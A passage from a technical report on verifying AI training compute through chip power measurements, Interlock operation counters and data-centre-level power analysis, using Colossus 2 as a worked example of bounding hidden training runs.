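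The check depends on honest reference recordings, using some to learn what declared work looks like and others to set the alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the threshold, the check no longer detected the hidden run that most resembled declared work. It raised no extra alarms on declared work, so the verifier would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

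An honest mistake can have the same effect. When recordings of an idle chip helped set the threshold but were missing from the other set, the check missed all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day of monitoring. A verifier can catch this failure by deliberately running some training and seeing whether the alarm goes off. That test does not catch every corrupted reference, because ordinary training is easier to detect than training mixed with declared work. With the 18 added windows, for example, the check still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training.

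### Why recognising work does not measure it

Both H200 studies identify the kind of work a chip is doing but don't measure how much it does. They deliberately use features that don't depend on the size of the signal, such as how its strength is spread across frequencies, so doubling the current at every moment would leave these features unchanged. An alarm from Kimpson's check also doesn't show that the work was training, because the check flagged almost all the non-AI work too.

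The probe can't measure total energy either. It responds to changes in current and misses anything slower than 34 cycles per second. A chip drawing a steady 100 W and one drawing a steady 400 W would both give a reading near zero. The verifier would need a separate energy meter or a single sensor that measures both steady and rapidly changing current. Such a sensor might not have to be very fast, because Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier did almost as well with about 39,000 readings a second as with 10 million.

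Recognition could still make some of the assumptions behind a low β more credible. For example, if the trace showed no sign of training, the verifier would have some reason to think any undeclared work was of another kind. But neither study converted its detection rates into a limit on the number of undeclared operations, so they don't provide a new value of β.

### Counting operations directly

A trusted device could avoid the uncertainty about energy by counting operations directly. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a component called an Interlock, through which all data and instructions must pass to enter or leave an AI chip. A tamper-resistant enclosure would stop the operator from bypassing it.

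The scheme counts the operations that contributed to a particular result, even when many chips worked on it. Each Interlock starts its count at zero and attaches a log to everything its chip sends out, listing how many operations each chip has contributed so far. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back. A's data now depends on 3,000 operations. If the chips kept only one running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Separate entries for A and B prevent this double counting. For a million chips, the log would be only about 30 megabytes.

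An operator could try to reset the operation count by saving a partly trained model and bringing it back in as new data. Petrie and Aarne would require an auditor to vouch for incoming data, or delay it. If each workload were limited to 10²⁶ operations and each restart took three months, reaching 10²⁷ would take more than two years.

Such a count is much closer than an energy reading to what laws on training computation require, because an energy reading covers everything a chip did and can't separate one model from another. But the scheme assumes that each Interlock knows how many operations its own chip has performed. Petrie and Aarne suggest getting this number from the chip's activity counters, from the programs sent to the chip, or from an estimate based on power. Using the counters requires trusting the chip, and estimating from power brings back the uncertainty the Interlock was meant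 to avoid. Reading the programs looks more promising, since the Interlock can read every instruction that enters the chip and could recompute a random sample of the results to check that the chip followed them.

Both sides would also have to trust the Interlock. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing its design, inspecting random samples, and combining processors from several manufacturers that check each other's results. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* advises against relying on any complex chip that two rival states must both trust, because there is no accepted way to prove that a chip has no hidden flaws. Petrie and Aarne estimate that, once manufacturers start work, chips with the Interlock built in would take roughly four to eight years to displace other chips in frontier AI development. Replacing the network card in existing servers would be quicker.

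A power meter is available sooner and can check the counter independently, since tampering with the counter doesn't change the energy the chip uses. Suppose a counter reports 10¹⁷ FP16 operations on an A100 in an hour. At 2.19 pJ each, these would take an average of 61 W, and overhead could add up to 101 W. If the meter shows 300 W, the counter may have missed some work. The verifier would have to investigate, because honest work that mostly moves data can use far more energy per operation. The evidence is clearer when the counter reports more operations than the energy bound allows. If the counter reports 200 trillion operations per second and the meter shows an average of 100 W, the bound allows at most 79 trillion, so either the count is wrong or the assumed energy floor is too high.

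## From one chip to a whole data centre

One A100 running at its FP16 peak would need about 10,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. Developers reach such totals by running many thousands of chips for months, so a verifier needs an upper bound on the computation the whole site can perform.

Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, is a useful example because a company filing gives its chip numbers. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the filing lists 110,000 GB200 chips using about 210 MW, 110,000 GB300 chips using 220 MW, and at least 220,000 more GB300s using over 400 MW. These figures cover the servers, and other computing equipment brings the site's IT power (the capacity of everything that computes, stores or moves data) to about 946 MW.

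Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated in November, still lists Colossus 2 at 946 MW, but a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle has overtaken it at about 1,037 MW. These are estimates of capacity, and a site may draw less. Epoch AI expects about 80% of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A verifier with a meter would use its own reading instead.

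### Where the power goes before it reaches the chips

Epoch AI has broken down the power use of a data centre full of GB200 servers at full load. For every watt the AI chips use, the servers use 1.53 W. Equipment outside the servers multiplies this by 1.14, and cooling and other building losses multiply the result by 1.4. The table applies these ratios to Colossus 2. The last column shows how many megawatts each share could vary by if the verifier knew it to within 10% either way.

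| Use | Power (MW) | Range at ±10% (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling, power conversion and lighting | 378 | 76 |
| Network switches and management computers outside the servers | 116 | 23 |
| Processors, memory, storage and links inside the servers | 288 | 57 |
| AI chips | 542 | |
| Whole site | 1,324 | 156 |

The chips get only 41% of the power entering the site. The building ratio of 1.4 is a general figure, so the true share for cooling at Colossus 2 could be quite different. The site also has its own gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, whose output a meter on the public grid connection would not record.

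*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses a different ratio. It multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.03 to include processors, switches and storage, and adds cooling separately. Dividing 946 MW by 2.03 leaves 466 MW for the chips, compared with 542 MW in the table. The ratio comes from the specifications of one NVIDIA server with H100 chips, and the paper lists applying it to every type of chip as a limitation. Epoch AI's documentation gives 1.82 for the same server, which would leave 520 MW.

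The highest and lowest of these estimates differ by about 76 MW. Over 90 days, at the B200's data-sheet figure of 0.44 pJ/op, that much power would support about 1.4×10²⁷ operations, or 14 times California's threshold. A verifier who wants an upper bound has to use the ratio that leaves the most power for the chips.

Even that ratio is safe only at full load. Pilz and colleagues calculate peak power and note that average consumption is usually a fraction of it. If the operator keeps the AI chips busy but leaves the servers' other processors nearly idle, the chips use a larger share of the power than any of these ratios implies. The verifier can therefore subtract only the least power the other equipment could use.

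### Why every uncertain share matters

As with a single chip, the operator can run the other equipment on as little power as possible and put the power saved towards hidden work. Any part of the site's power use that the verifier doesn't know exactly therefore widens the overhead range.

With the 10% uncertainties in the table, the total range is 156 MW. Over 90 days, that much power would support 2.8×10²⁷ operations at 0.44 pJ each, about a third of what the chips could do at their peak rate. Uncertainty about the chips' own idle power would add only 18 MW if each of the 440,000 chips had the same 41.2 W range as an A100.

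The operator controls all three shares and can reduce them together, so the combined range can be wider than the typical figure of about 98 MW for shares that vary independently, whose errors would partly cancel. The operator can also change the shares by much more than 10%. According to Epoch AI, air-cooled and water-cooled chillers differ in efficiency by up to a factor of two.

Metering the computing equipment separately from the cooling would narrow the range by 76 MW. The remaining 80 MW comes from equipment that shares racks and cables with the AI chips, so reducing it requires meters much closer to the chips.

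### A small percentage of a very large number

The following calculation estimates what the chips at Colossus 2 could do in 90 days, using the 2.03 ratio:

946 MW / 2.03 = 466 MW

466 MW × 7.78 million seconds = 3.6×10¹⁵ joules

3.6×10¹⁵ joules / 0.44 pJ = 8.2×10²⁷ operations

Epoch AI's estimate of the site's peak rate, 2.2×10²¹ 8-bit operations per second, gives a similar answer. If the chips run at half that rate in 16-bit arithmetic, they could perform 8.6×10²⁷ operations in 90 days. The two answers should be close, because 0.44 pJ/op is the B200's rated power divided by its peak rate. At full power, the verifier therefore learns almost nothing from the energy reading that they couldn't work out from the number of chips and the elapsed time.

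The lowest bound on hidden compute for an A100, without measuring overhead directly, was a β of 0.059. The same fraction of the site's 8.2×10²⁷ operations is 4.9×10²⁶, so a verifier who had accounted for 94% of the site's capacity would still have to allow for a hidden training run almost five times California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Ruling out a hidden run at that threshold would require a β of 0.012.

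These numbers are only illustrative, because Kimpson and colleagues measured β on A100s and nobody has published a value for the chips at Colossus 2. The true energy floor may also be well below 0.44 pJ/op, since the A100's 16-bit floor was about 40% below its data-sheet figure.

The calculation also counts only 16-bit operations. GB200s run NVFP4 at four times their 16-bit rate and GB300s at six times. With one GB200 for every three GB300s, the site's peak in NVFP4 would be about 5.5 times its 16-bit peak, or roughly 4.7×10²⁸ operations in 90 days. Under a law that counts every operation equally, 10²⁶ operations is 0.2% of that total.

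### Why many chips are harder than one

Kimpson and colleagues do not give a version of β for a whole facility. Each chip has its own limit on spare time, and the operator chooses how to divide the declared work among the chips and number formats. How much computation the operator can hide depends on that choice, and Kimpson and colleagues leave open how to calculate the worst case.

Two A100s on one meter illustrate part of the difficulty. Suppose the operator declares that chip A is doing 250 trillion FP16 operations per second, 80% of its peak, and that chip B is idle. Chip A could draw from about 275 W to its full 400 W, depending on the values it multiplies. The operator uses the values that need the least energy, which leaves 125 W for undeclared work. Chip A has only 20% of its time left, enough for 125 trillion INT8 operations per second. But chip B has enough free time to use the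 full 125 W, which supports 245 trillion INT8 operations per second at 0.51 pJ each.

A meter on each chip would reveal the extra power on chip B, because an idle A100 draws no more than about 101 W. On a shared meter, the saving on chip A offsets the extra power on chip B. In a large data centre, the operator can combine small savings from thousands of busy chips to run hidden work on chips that are supposed to be idle.

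Operators can also hide computation at sites with more than one type of chip. For example, an operator with both A100s and B200s could declare that a job ran on the A100s but run it on the B200s. Going by the data sheets, each operation would then use 0.44 pJ instead of 1.28, which saves enough energy for almost two more operations on a B200. Re-running the job on a trusted A100 would not reveal this, since the job would use the expected amount of energy there, so the verifier would have to confirm which chips ran the job.

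Chips of the same model can differ in efficiency too. The gap was only 2–3% among the A100s tested, but a large site may hold chips from different production runs and with different amounts of wear. An operator who knew which chips were most efficient could run the declared work on those and submit the others for the verifier's tests.

### Which errors average out

Independent random errors in the chips' readings matter less as more chips are added, because they partly cancel and the error in the total grows only with the square root of the number of chips. An error that is the same on every chip grows in proportion to the number of chips.

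For example, suppose the power readings for 440,000 chips each have a typical error of 10 W. If the errors are random and independent, the typical error in the total is 10 W × √440,000, or about 6.6 kW. Over 90 days, that much power would support only 1.2×10²³ operations at 0.44 pJ each. If every reading is 10 W too low, the total is 4.4 MW too low, which is enough power for 7.8×10²⁵ operations over the same period.

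Meter noise and accidental differences between chips can average out in this way, provided the operator doesn't choose which chips the verifier tests. An energy floor that is too high does not average out, because the same mistake applies to every chip. Neither does a wrong estimate of the cooling load on a hot day, or a deliberate decision to run every chip at a lower voltage.

When a single meter covers the whole site, errors can't average out across instruments. If the meter reads 1% too low at 946 MW, it fails to record 9.5 MW. If all of that power reached the chips, it would support 1.7×10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

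### Small sites and idle sites

The same percentages are much less of a problem at a small site. At 0.44 pJ/op and with the 2.03 ratio, a site with less than 11.5 MW of IT power, enough for about 5,700 B200s, cannot perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. The verifier can therefore rule out a run of that size without knowing anything about the declared work.

The cut-off falls from 11.5 MW to 5.7 MW assuming all the IT power can reach the chips, and to 1.4 MW assuming the chips can also run NVFP4 at a quarter of the energy per operation. It also falls as the period gets longer. Under the original assumptions, it is 2.8 MW over a year.

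At larger sites, the verifier has to rely on checks of the declared work. The table shows what several of the A100's β values would mean at Colossus 2, and the largest site at which the possible hidden work would stay below 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

| Checks and assumptions | β | Hidden operations at Colossus 2 | Largest site below 10²⁶ hidden operations (MW of IT power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared format checked | 1.16 | 9.6×10²⁷ | 9.9 |
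| Declared work re-run, clock known | 0.34 | 2.8×10²⁷ | 34 |
| Re-run, clock known and overhead measured | 0.14 | 1.2×10²⁷ | 82 |
| Re-run, clock known, with assumptions about hidden work and idle state | 0.059 | 4.9×10²⁶ | 195 |
| All of these | 0.030 | 2.5×10²⁶ | 383 |

A very large site that is nearly idle is harder to check than a small one. Spread over Colossus 2's 440,000 chips, an IT power of 11.5 MW is only 26 W per chip, which is less than an idle A100 draws. The site could get below 11.5 MW only by switching most of its chips off. If it left them on and each chip's idle power varied over the same 41.2 W range as the A100's, the resulting 18 MW of uncertainty would be enough for 3.2×10²⁶ operations in 90 days. An operator who wants to show that a large site is unused therefore has to cut the power to its chips.

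### Detecting training in a site's power

Training is easier to recognise with many chips. During a large run, all the chips compute at the same time and then exchange results, roughly once a second. Their power rises and falls together, so the swing in total power grows in proportion to the number of chips, while independent fluctuations grow only with the square root of that number.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a verifier could detect this rhythm with a meter on a rack or a whole facility. They simulated the power draw of a data centre whose main workload was serving a finished model to users, then replaced that workload with a training run. Smaller training jobs ran in the background in both cases.

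The rhythm of a real training run drifts as chips heat up or network links slow down. The researchers therefore split each five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and looked for a strong frequency that changed only gradually from one piece to the next. This method detected at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a training run. The detection rate of a simpler test, which looked for a fixed frequency, fell from 98% to 59% when the rhythm drifted slightly.

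The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Such a meter is far less demanding than the probes that Gargiulo and Kulp clamped to a chip's supply cable, and it could also record total energy.

The researchers then tried eight ways of changing the workload to hide the rhythm. Only large variations in the amount of work between model updates hid most recordings. The most effective version escaped detection in 73% of five-minute recordings, but the detection method still caught 87% of such runs within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run.

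Varying the work this way didn't slow the chips down, but it made training less efficient. In a test on a 30-million-parameter model, the operator needed 93% more computation to reach the same loss. If that also held for large models, 4.9×10²⁶ hidden operations at Colossus 2 would achieve about as much as 2.5×10²⁶ operations of ordinary training.

The detection rates depend on simulated data. The training part of the simulation draws on published measurements, but the researchers built the model of ordinary user traffic themselves and have not checked it against a real facility. Other regular loads, such as a server processing long batches of requests, could also set off the alarm. And if an agreement allowed some training, the method could detect a run but not measure its size.

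Batteries could defeat the method by supplying power while the chips compute and recharging while they communicate. If the chips at Colossus 2 drew 466 MW while computing and 30% less while communicating, with 0.7 seconds of computing in each one-second cycle, a store of only about 8 kWh could smooth out the swing in power. But it would have to recharge once a second, at nearly 100 MW, which would need expensive equipment and wear the store out. Colossus 2 already has a battery facility, and other operators may install similar equipment to protect the grid. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a meter between the store and the chips, where the swing is still visible, or on the store itself, which would have to charge and discharge in time with the training.
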